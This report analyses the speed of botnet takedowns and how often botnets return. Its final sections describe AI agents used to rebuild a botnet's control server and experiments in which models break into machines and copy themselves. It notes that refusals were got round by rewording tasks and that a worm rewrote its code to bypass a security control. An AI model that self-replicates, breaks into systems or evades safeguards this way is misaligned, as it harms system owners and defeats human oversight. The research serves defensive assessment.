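Question marks in the table show uncertain start dates.

| Botnet | First seen | Investigation or joint work began | Strike | Age at strike | From strike to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | November 2008 | December 2008 to January 2009 | 12 February 2009 | 12 weeks | Immediate for control of versions A and B, except for names missed in March |
| Gameover Zeus | September 2011 | September 2011 or June 2012 (?) | 30 May 2014 | 2 years 8 months | Hours to win control, up to six weeks to confirm it |
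| Trickbot | 2016 | ? | 12 October 2020 | About 4 years | Six days to disable 94% of known servers |
| Emotet | 2014 | August 2018 | Late January 2021 | More than 6 years | Days for control, three months for removal |
| Qakbot | 2007 or 2008 | ? | 25 August 2023 | About 15 years | Minutes for each machine that was online |
| Lumma | 2022 | ? | May 2025 | About 3 years | Days, but activity was growing again within weeks |
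| Sality | 2003 | 2017 (?) | 31 August 2026 | 23 years | Days for control |

Defenders may work against a botnet for much less time than it has existed. Emotet had existed for more than six years, but German police had been investigating it for about two and a half. Europol began supporting work against Sality in 2017, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*, but somebody may have started earlier, and the partners may not have worked on it continuously. The FBI's count of Qakbot infections starts in September 2022, eleven months before the strike, but agents could have copied those records later. The date of Conficker's first appearance is also disputed, since Piscitello puts it in October 2008, a month before SRI saw attacks jump.

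Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* cites CrowdStrike's account, accessed on 4 September, for a figure of more than 33,000 machines infected with Sality, up from the 15,000 first reported. Machines behind routers became visible only when they contacted a sinkhole, which could explain the increase. If so, the takedown was still reaching new machines several days after it began.

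### What took the time

Defenders had to understand a network before they could disable it, and peer-to-peer designs made this slow. The researchers who spoke to Krebs on Security had studied Gameover Zeus for two and a half years. Their first attack on it failed because they did not know about a layer of relay machines that still connected the bots to the operators. The operators studied each attack and strengthened the botnet, so attacking too early made the next attempt harder, although some of the operators' hurried changes contained features that the researchers later used against the network.

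Analysts reverse-engineered Conficker much faster. Several people the Rendon Group interviewed said six months would have been far too long.

Judges usually acted quickly once they had a complete application. The FBI applied for a Qakbot warrant on 21 August 2023, and the operation began four days later. Microsoft obtained its restraining order against Amadey and StealC in one day. Roger Grimes of the security company KnowBe4 describes a slower process in SecurityInfoWatch, with hundreds of warrants and "months of slow and cautious judicial approval". Both accounts can be true, because a large case needs approval in many places. Investigators also have to collect the evidence first, and they test their software to satisfy a judge that it will not damage victims' computers. Anyone who needs a court order faces this delay, but the Conficker volunteers mostly did not need one.

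Coordinating across borders also caused delays. Authorities in more than ten countries worked on Gameover Zeus. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, says the first strike of Operation Endgame, in May 2024, came out of investigations running since the Emotet takedown more than three years earlier. A second large strike followed within a year, and Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that it took more than 300 servers offline. The existing coalition probably made the second strike faster, although some of the investigations behind it may have begun before the first.

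In June 2026, Dutch police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) announced that they had acted against 200 servers controlling at least 17 million infected devices. All the servers were in the Netherlands, so one country's authorities could take the whole control system offline, wherever the victims were.

Investigators kept their plan secret and waited until everything was ready before acting against Bogachev's group, because the FBI feared that the group would destroy evidence if it found out. Michael Sandee of the security company Fox-IT told Motherboard that "having patience was our biggest challenge".

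Victims lost money while defenders prepared the takedown. Cryptolocker, ransomware that spread through Gameover Zeus, appeared around September 2013, when preparations were already well under way. The Justice Department cites an estimate that victims paid more than $27 million in the ransomware's first two months. It is unclear whether an earlier strike would have worked, since previous attempts had failed.

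Conficker's defenders acted faster by giving up secrecy. By late March, at least 300 people were on the coalition's mailing list, and some members worried that Conficker's author was reading it. But the coalition could hardly have recruited the registries in time without many people finding out.

Investigators also chose to wait until they could strike everything at once. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* reports that CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver cut all four of Glassworm's control channels together on 26 May 2026. Had they left one working, the operators could have used it to restore the other three. But a joint strike has to wait until the slowest partner is ready. The risk of restoration is a good reason to wait for every channel of one botnet, but a weaker reason to delay a strike that is ready so that it can join an "action week" against several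 unrelated kinds of malware, as may have happened in Operation Endgame.

Microsoft acted against Trickbot before it had a complete list of the botnet's servers because the U.S. election was approaching. This was reasonable because the company needed to suppress the botnet for only three weeks and could tolerate its eventual return.

### Luck and readiness in the fast cases

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and shut itself down if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who tracked botnets, found the address in a sample of the worm. Nobody owned it, and he registered it for about $10 to count infected machines, not knowing that this would act as a kill switch.

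*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that WannaCry's kill switch halted the attack after seven hours. It estimates that WannaCry still caused about $1 billion in damage, and that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, another destructive worm of 2017, could have caused on the order of $100 billion.

Defenders were lucky that WannaCry had a kill switch at all, and the switch did nothing for files that the worm had already encrypted. Preparation helped Hutchins find it within hours. He routinely registered unclaimed addresses that he found in malware, and he had a sinkhole ready to receive the traffic. Without that habit, defenders might have taken days to discover what the address did.

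The seizure of VPNFilter's domain in May 2018 depended much less on luck. The malware had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices. On 22 May, the FBI asked a federal judge in Pittsburgh for control of the domain, toknowall.com, and had it the next day.

Restarting a device infected with VPNFilter removed most of the malware but left a small program that had to download the rest again. This program first looked for a server address hidden in photographs on an image-sharing site and, if that failed, tried toknowall.com. The photographs had already disappeared, and an American company ran the .com registry, so one court order could close the main remaining route. The FBI then asked owners to restart their devices, which removed the more harmful parts of the malware and made the devices contact the FBI's server, revealing their addresses. The surviving program also listened for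 a special message, so the operators could still get in by sending one directly to a device.

The one-day seizure followed a long investigation. FBI agents had been working on the case since at least August 2017, and Cisco Talos researchers had studied the malware for months. Talos published before finishing its analysis because infections in Ukraine were rising sharply. VPNFilter's dependence on one domain allowed the agents to act quickly, but only because they had already prepared the case.

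Microsoft's comparison of its responses to four worms suggests that practice helps. The company released a free removal tool within 38 days of Blaster in 2003, but within three days of Sasser in 2004 and Zotob in 2005. The tool for Conficker's version B took 16 days, partly because Microsoft had not considered an emergency release necessary for the first outbreak. The number of systems that received the relevant security update in its first week rose from 36 million for Blaster to 409 million for Conficker, though some of this growth reflects the larger number of computers in use. Despite the faster patching, Conficker infected millions of machines.

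### The botnet that moved in six minutes

After a takedown, the months of preparation matter less than how quickly defenders can remove whatever the operators build next. Conficker's developers responded in four days, and Trickbot's operators added about ten servers a day. In March 2026, a criminal used an AI agent to set up a new control server in six minutes.

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses more than 200 session logs from a criminal known as "bandcampro", who gave instructions in Russian to Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets an AI model write code and run commands. The criminal's botnet consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic. Firewalls and antivirus software had started to block its connections, so the criminal decided to move it to a different kind of control system.

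The agent had already summarised the old system in a two-page guide. On 23 March, the criminal told it to study the migration instructions. It packed up the server code, installed it on a rented server, connected this to the internet through the company Cloudflare, and fixed two errors without help. The logs give these times, in UTC:

- 12:42: the criminal gave the instruction.
- 12:48: the new server was running.
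- 14:20: the criminal returned from a break, and the agent reported that no infected machines had connected.
- 15:12: the agent worked out that Cloudflare was dividing traffic between the old and new servers, and told the criminal to shut down the old one.
- 15:22: the criminal had done so, and all the machines were back.

The six minutes therefore cover only the server. The botnet worked again after two hours and 40 minutes, and the criminal was on a break for more than half of that time. Trend Micro also says debugging took ten minutes, but this counts only the time after the agent found the cause. An hour passed between the agent's report that machines were missing and their return.

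Trend Micro recommends its own security products at the end of its report, so it has a reason to make the threat sound new. But its detailed log times make the basic story credible, especially since they weaken its own headline. They show that an AI agent can do the routine work of setting up a small control server. Trend Micro estimates that an experienced developer could have written the code within a day, so an agent would save a skilled operator hours and might give an unskilled one a new ability. The instructions are in three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, which other criminals could easily copy and give to another AI agent.

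One criminal with eight machines is weak evidence about large botnets, which may need hundreds of servers and several layers of relays. The criminal also could not always get around the agent's safeguards, and the agent refused to build a program that would spread itself through a network.

Even so, the case suggests that defenders would have less of a speed advantage than they had against Trickbot. Microsoft's team needed just under three hours to find a new server and have it disabled. In that time, an agent that takes six minutes per server could set up almost 30, if the criminal had enough rented machines and accounts.

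But the infected machines also have to find the new server. They found it at the dental clinic because the criminal still controlled the Cloudflare connection that led to both servers. The move was a response to blocking, and nobody had seized anything. If defenders had taken over that connection first, the agent could still have started a new server in six minutes, but the eight computers would have had no obvious way to reach it.

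## How often do botnets return after a takedown?

No study has established a general return rate for botnets, partly because different things can come back. The same code may reappear, as it did when StealC's seller offered a new program built from the old one. The same operators may switch to other methods, as Qakbot's allegedly did. Their customers may move to another service, or a rival may take over the infected machines. When Emotet returned in 2021, the same operators used the old code but infected new machines.

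Victims care about the total amount of crime, which none of these quite measures. That total can recover even if nobody affected by the takedown comes back.

### Sites, visitors and attacks

The best data on these differences come from booters, sites where customers pay a few dollars a month to flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two rounds of booter seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the sites beforehand, so they had little reason to understate the seizures' effects.

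On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Of these, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 did not return during the study, which ran until September 2023.

About half of the booters came back, but their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had before the seizure. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but were back to normal within about six weeks. The researchers tracked attacks through four separate sources: two networks of decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the attack totals that booters publish.

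New small booters opened, and two large ones that accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks had survived. Vu and colleagues think that demand persisted and that customers found other suppliers or methods.

The seizure may not have caused all of the six-week drop, since attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four sources also recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

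The police had also tried to make customers distrust the market. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters and warned people who registered on them. Over two months, weekly messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300. Users of a large hacking forum also talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier. These efforts probably helped persuade some operators to quit, but they did not keep the number of attacks down.

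Booter takedowns are an imperfect guide to botnet takedowns. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers and need no infected machines, so an operator can reopen by buying a new domain, which is usually faster than rebuilding a botnet.

### Spam after McColo

On 11 November 2008, two companies disconnected McColo, a hosting firm in California, from the internet after the Washington Post showed them evidence of what its customers were doing. They acted without a court order. This cut off the control servers of six major botnets, so the machines in those botnets could no longer send spam (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*).

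*Spam data and trends* (Google, 2009) reports that spam in the business email Google filtered fell by 70% after the McColo shutdown. By January it had risen 156% from that low, to about 77% of its old level, and it recovered fully by the second half of March, four months after the shutdown. Symantec saw the old volumes return sooner, by early February, according to *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009).

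Even a temporary drop prevents some harm. If $V_0$ is the daily volume of spam before a takedown, $V(t)$ the volume on day $t$ afterwards, and $T$ the day on which it recovers, the benefit in days' worth of spam is

$$
B = \int_0^T \left(1 - \frac{V(t)}{V_0}\right) dt .
$$

Joining Google's three figures with straight lines gives an estimate of roughly five to six weeks' worth of spam prevented. The booter seizure prevented only one to two and a half weeks' worth of attacks, even if attacks stayed 20–40% lower for the full six weeks.

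The size of the drop also depends on where it is measured. Clayton examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were sent to addresses that did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Total spam fell much less steeply, so a company that counted only these rejections would have greatly overstated the effect.

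### Twelve spam takedowns compared

The spam research that Ife and colleagues summarised covers McColo and 11 later events. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (2015), Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used, which received 127 billion messages over ten years. For each of 260 internet providers, they divided the number of IP addresses sending spam by the number of customers, then modelled how this ratio changed from week to week.

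The model predicted each week's ratio mainly from the previous week's, with adjustments for factors such as national income. To this the researchers added a separate term, $\beta_j$, for each week $j$ from the takedown to six weeks later. The estimated change over the whole period is

$$
e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 + \dots + \beta_6} - 1 .
$$

The table gives their estimates for spam-sending addresses worldwide.

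| Event | Date | Change in the first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | November 2008 | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | December 2009 | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | March 2010 | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com, which closed itself | October 2010 | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab | October 2010 | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock | March 2011 | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood | April 2011 | −7.3% | +13.8% |
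| Kelihos | September 2011 | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos, second version | April 2012 | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp arrests | June 2012 | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum | July 2012 | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | January 2013 | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the 12 events reduced the number of spam-sending addresses in the first week, but only three were followed by a lower number after six weeks. Edwards and colleagues could not attribute any later changes to a takedown.

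Not everything was back to normal after six weeks. The estimate for Rustock was still 14% below the starting level. The increases also do not show that takedowns cause spam, because the model cannot separate a takedown from anything else that affected spam in the same weeks. Cutting off Virut, for example, can hardly have doubled the number of spam-sending machines in the world. Some of the six-week periods also overlapped, so the figures for Bredolab, Coreflood and Grum each include the effects of the preceding event.

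For their McColo estimate, Edwards and colleagues counted the addresses that sent spam, while Google counted messages. Their results seem to conflict, because Google still saw less spam in January than before the shutdown, but they could both be right if more machines were each sending less. Google suspected in March that spammers were building botnets of this kind to avoid drawing attention to their new hosting companies. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also reports that the number of known spam sources kept growing, although 87% of spam-sending regions saw some reduction.

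Police physically seized servers in the two most successful cases, Bredolab and Rustock. Seizure may well work better than cutting off communication, but there are only two cases, and both happened within a few months of December 2010, when spam began a long decline. Edwards and colleagues think other measures did more than takedowns to reduce spam. Email filters had improved, and card companies later pressured the banks that handled spammers' payments.

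All these estimates rest on one spam trap, which may have received spam from only a few gangs. After mid-2012 its figures also diverged from those of Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, so the results for Grum and Virut are the least reliable.

### Missed domains and new versions

Sometimes a botnet seems to return because defenders never disabled all of it. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) looked for domains that three Microsoft takedowns had missed. They started with the domains that were listed in the court papers or that Microsoft had sinkholed. They then searched a large North American internet provider's records for other domains that had pointed to the same servers in the week before each takedown, and kept those that known malware had contacted. Finally, they compared how often the provider's customers looked up each set of domains.

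In the takedowns of Kelihos in 2011 and a Zeus botnet in 2012, other malware domains attracted slightly fewer lookups than the domains in the court papers, so Microsoft had probably found the important ones. In the 3322.org case, the other malware domains attracted about 14 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft had sinkholed. Much of that traffic could have come from unrelated criminals who shared the servers. Still, these domains kept working after the takedown, so the people using them did not need to rebuild anything.

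Kelihos came back even though Microsoft had missed few of its important domains. Nadji and colleagues found that the malware had a peer-to-peer backup channel, which may have helped the operators restart the botnet. They also examined 45 botnets active in April 2013 and judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through their domains alone. If that was right, most takedowns were technically manageable, and the bigger problem was that operators could start again.

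Ife and colleagues saw three different responses in the download records they studied, which they sampled one day a week for a year:

- Dridex, which stole banking passwords, grew during a 60-day sinkhole operation in late 2015. Police had arrested one of its operators in August, so the rest may have prepared. The sinkhole may also have covered the servers that gave orders but not those that delivered the malware.
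- Dorkbot used fewer servers for a short time after its takedown. Its activity had always varied so much that the researchers could not be sure the takedown was responsible.
- Upatre, which installed other malware, declined sharply after police in Moscow arrested the operators of Dyre, its main customer, and seized their equipment. In April 2016 it moved to new servers and began using a domain generation algorithm.

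Counting returned malware would miss much of this. Dridex never went away, and Upatre's operators changed how they worked five months after the arrests.

### Rivals and the machines left behind

A takedown can also benefit other criminals. A botnet that controls a hacked router or camera often keeps rival botnets out. If defenders cut off the botnet's control without fixing the flaw it exploited, anyone else who knows about the flaw can take over the device.

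In August 2025, U.S. authorities disrupted a botnet that criminals had used for some of the largest attacks yet seen. McMillan (2025), in *Overlords of the Internet*, reports that the action freed as many as 95,000 devices and that rivals raced to capture them. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, said that the operators of a botnet called Aisuru took more than a quarter of them. The operators immediately began launching record-breaking attacks. On 1 September, the network company Cloudflare reported an attack of 11.5 trillion bits per second, enough to fill more than 50,000 home connections.

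Aisuru already had its own devices, so it is unclear how much of its power came from the captured ones. But the owners of those captured devices gained nothing, because their devices moved from a botnet that the authorities had disabled to one that was still attacking people.

Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of Android TV boxes, later grew past two million devices. In late March 2026, police from several countries acted against both Aisuru and Kimwolf. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported in June that this had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia. This is weak evidence about the effect elsewhere, because the claim appears to come from StormWall, which sells DDoS protection, and concerns only Russia, which has many enemies for unrelated reasons.

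TV boxes also supply residential proxy services, which rent out people's home internet connections so that customers can hide where their traffic comes from. Google disrupted one such network, IPIDEA, in January 2026. In July, Google and the FBI acted against another, NetNut, which used more than two million home devices. Google found that at least 316 groups of attackers had used NetNut in a single week in June (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). Some may have moved there from IPIDEA, but Google's count does not show where they came from.

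In November, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of 1.3 million TV boxes. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware before selling the boxes and charged criminals for access to them. Cutting off Videostrong closed a route into the boxes that many criminals shared. This should prevent more displacement than disabling one customer's botnet, provided nobody else can get into the boxes.

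Displacement can also happen between countries. Edwards and colleagues found that six weeks after the Grum takedown, the share of spam-sending addresses had fallen in South America and risen almost everywhere else. They suggest that operators who lose machines in one region may look for new ones in another. A country that measured only its own infections could then think a takedown had succeeded when the operators had just moved elsewhere.

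### Do repeated strikes do better?

Early attempts to reduce spam through repeated takedowns had discouraging results. After McColo, internet companies disconnected two more hosting firms that criminals used, 3FN and the Latvian firm Real Host. Google's *Q3'09 Spam & Virus Trends from Postini* (2009) reports that spam fell by 30% each time. The drop after 3FN was temporary, and spam recovered within two days of Real Host's disconnection in August 2009. McColo's disconnection may have had a larger effect because it hosted more of the important servers. By August, spammers had also had nine months to spread their servers around.

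Police acted against booters again in May 2023, seizing 11 of them. Vu and colleagues found that all 11 returned, half within 42 hours, and that the number of attacks did not change significantly. Nine of the 11 had already returned after the December seizure, and their operators had become quicker at it, typically getting a new domain working an hour after registering it.

The interval between strikes may explain part of the disappointment. Suppose that a strike cuts attacks by a fraction $d$ and that they then recover steadily over $R$ weeks. If police strike every $S$ weeks, and $S$ is longer than $R$, the average reduction is

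$$
\frac{dR}{2S} .
$$

The two booter seizures were about 20 weeks apart. If each seizure cut attacks by 30% and attacks took six weeks to recover, seizures at that interval would reduce attacks by only 4.5% on average. On the same assumptions, seizures every three weeks would reduce them by about 22%. The May 2023 result suggests that later seizures may work less well, so the 22% figure is probably too high.

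Continuous pressure has worked somewhat better. Microsoft suppressed Trickbot's servers for a few weeks by returning to court whenever new ones appeared. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that targeted customers instead. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters (DDoS-for-hire services) that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements stopped.

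Operation Endgame is the largest attempt to strike malware services repeatedly. Police targeted Trickbot in the first round, in May 2024, and had to target it again in the second, in May 2025. The second round also hit DanaBot, a malware service that stole banking details. The security company Zscaler found a new version of DanaBot in use about six months later.

Takedowns targeted StealC in both June and November 2026. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that the November round took 235 servers and 257 domains from three malware operations, including 102 servers linked to StealC. In June, Bitsight had counted 182 server addresses for StealC and Amadey together. StealC therefore had a sizeable set of servers less than five months after the first takedown.

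It is less clear how many of those 102 servers were new. *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026) describes the November action as a continuation of June's work, so some may have been servers that police had missed or could not reach then. Earlier reports of a rebuilt network suggest that at least some were replacements.

The November round also showed how quickly new services can become important. CastleRAT, a program for controlling infected computers remotely, lost 120 servers, the most of any target, though it had been known only since 2025, after Endgame began. Some of its customers may have come from services that police had already disrupted, but Otto and Zorz give no evidence of this.

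Repeated takedowns still have benefits that server counts don't measure. Investigators can learn from each seizure, and the November action recovered login details stolen from 6.4 million victims. These are good reasons to continue the takedowns, but they don't show that the malware services are shrinking.

### Why returns are easier to notice

Security companies write about well-known botnets that come back, but operators who give up seldom announce it. Among the 23 booters that did not return after December 2022, Vu and colleagues found only two whose operators openly gave up, by offering the source code for sale or looking for freelance work.

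Vu and colleagues checked what happened to every seized booter site and found that 52% came back. Somebody who relied on public announcements would have seen 25 returns and two departures, and might have concluded that 93% came back.

Their figures for May 2023 show another form of the same bias. The return rate rose from 52% to 100%, but by then police were mostly targeting booters that had already survived one seizure. The less committed operators had left, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how often a typical booter would return.

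Research on botnets may overstate how often they return after a takedown. Nadji and colleagues chose recent, well-known takedowns, and Edwards and colleagues studied major botnets that sent a lot of spam. Operators of large, profitable botnets have the most reason to rebuild. Small botnets may disappear more often, but few people check whether they do.

Other errors make takedowns look more effective than they are. Some of the 23 missing operators may have opened new booters under different names, which would be counted as both a closure and a new booter. Police may also act against a botnet already declining, as StealC was in early 2026, and get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway.

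The measured return rate also depends on how long the follow-up lasts. Emotet was gone for almost ten months after police took over its servers, so a study that ended after nine would have counted it as dead. A fair comparison would list every botnet that defenders attacked, record how long observers watched each one, and count those that had not returned as not yet back. The booter study comes closest, but it covers nine months, and booter services are much easier to restart than botnets.

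## What can self-copying AI agents do today?

People rebuilt Emotet, StealC and the booters after takedowns. A self-copying AI agent would have to do this work itself by finding another machine, breaking in, moving its model there and starting the copy. In 2025, the best AI models could do only part of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven of them on the separate skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes models that could deal with companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves there and keep their access. Researchers have since tested agents on the whole sequence.

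### Breaking in and starting a copy

In Palisade Research's May 2026 experiments, Air and colleagues linked two simulated computers on an isolated network. One ran an AI agent, and the other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one fairly simple flaw. They told the agent to break in and install a complete copy of a model, its software and its instructions. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

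Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, but the improvement is too large to be chance. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

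These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures. But refusals were unreliable, because models often agreed when the researchers described the same task differently.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of runs.

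| Model acting as the agent | Refused | Took full control of the target | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 58% | 33% |

Breaking in was the easier part for every model in the table. Opus 4.5 took control of the target every time but usually failed to get the copy working. Most of the rise to 81% therefore came from better software installation, because the earlier Claude models could already break into the targets.

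A copy also has to be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. The researchers then stopped it. They had told each copy where to find the next target, so it did not have to search for one.

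Such a chain would often break. The researchers measured the steps separately with Qwen3.5-122B and got success rates of 19%, 9% and 6%. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries ($0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.001$), but an agent outside a test could keep trying.

### A worm that tries again

Guan and colleagues ran their AI worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. Nobody intervened after the launch. On average, the worm took full control of 23 machines and started copies of itself on 20 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

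Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the chance of a complete attack succeeding at about 37%. The worm still spread because other copies retried the machines where earlier attacks had failed, each working out its own approach. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%. Some machines were much harder to break into than others, which made retrying less effective, but the copies also shared passwords they had found, which helped.

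In about two-thirds of failed break-ins, the model chose a suitable approach but failed because of errors in the code it wrote. Newer models write better code, so a worm built today would probably fail less often.

The model could not have done this alone. It made too many mistakes installing copies, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of the installation. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Their software also supplied technical guidance when the model needed it. On three more machines with newly disclosed flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts after receiving published information about the flaws. Guan and colleagues have withheld the software, so anyone building a similar worm would have to develop their own.

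The main experiment also did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. To run several networks at once, the researchers let all the copies use a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm set up its model and launched a copy in 69% of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly than theirs did.

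The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a local security control, although nobody had instructed it to modify itself. The researchers had placed their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter it.

### Small models on household devices

Both experiments needed GPUs that few machines on the internet have. Zhou and Freeman, who both work at Anthropic, investigated whether a worm could run on cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026).

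*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test in which researchers divided a version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes. The model has 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model, but together the boxes could run it slowly.

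A worm would also encounter devices its creator had not prepared for. Ordinary malware usually needs a version written in advance for each type of hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types they tried.

A test of spreading used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

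Small models did better when they left notes for later copies. Success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm could therefore get better at spreading without anyone retraining its model.

No single experiment combined all the parts. Gemma 4 ran on real TV boxes, but models of its size could not spread unaided. GLM-5.2, a larger model, could spread, but it did so on cloud computers.

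Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small self-copying models may be possible soon afterwards. This is a reasonable forecast of model ability, given how quickly the Claude and Qwen models improved in Palisade's tests. It is weaker evidence that a worm would survive on real devices, which lose power and network connections and may have too little storage.

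They also expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Palisade's results would imply a much faster pace. If each copy makes one attempt every $\tau$ hours and succeeds with probability $p$, the doubling time is

$$
\frac{\tau \ln 2}{\ln(1+p)} .
$$

If each copy made one attempt an hour and 33% of attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double every 2.4 hours. At 6%, it would take about 12 hours. But this assumes that every copy always has another vulnerable machine with a GPU within reach, which is unrealistic. Guan and colleagues' worm spread at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets, so it had no constant doubling time.

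Self-copying agents that double in number every few days could still outpace a takedown. At three days per doubling, they would grow from one device to two million, the size the TV-box botnet Kimwolf reached, in 21 doublings, or nine weeks. Conficker's defenders, who were unusually quick, took twelve weeks to organise.

### Why powerful exploits were scarce

A worm can grow this quickly only if it can break into enough machines. Halstead and Righetti studied the danger that AI could help people write destructive worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. They argue that the hardest part is developing an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that needs no action from the user and lets the attacker run programs with extensive privileges.

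Their main evidence comes from several such exploits that the U.S. National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Within two months, attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya, so the remaining work evidently did not take long. Two worms are a small sample, but the experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed broadly agreed, and many rated exploit development at least ten times as hard as the other tasks.

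Halstead and Righetti asked experts, and forecasters chosen for their excellent prediction records, when AI would remove this obstacle. They defined this as the point when a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone with an advanced AI model, could develop an elite exploit in three months. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey.

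The survey closed in January 2026. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti say both forecasts "now appear conservative". When they wrote, they did not think AI had crossed their threshold, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would cross it. They had not studied Mythos's exploits in depth, so their comment is a warning about the forecasts rather than a new estimate.

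The worm that Guan and colleagues built looked for a different weakness in each machine, so it did not need an elite exploit. Many of these weaknesses were ordinary mistakes, such as default passwords. This approach was slow, and the worm took a week to reach about 20 machines, while WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands within days. A worm whose model could also develop elite exploits might spread both quickly and widely.

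### The dispute over realism

Critics object that the researchers made the break-ins too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, pointed out that the machines in Anthropic's spreading test required no password. Nolan reports that he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. Palisade's targets stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and every machine on Guan and colleagues' network had at least one exploitable flaw.

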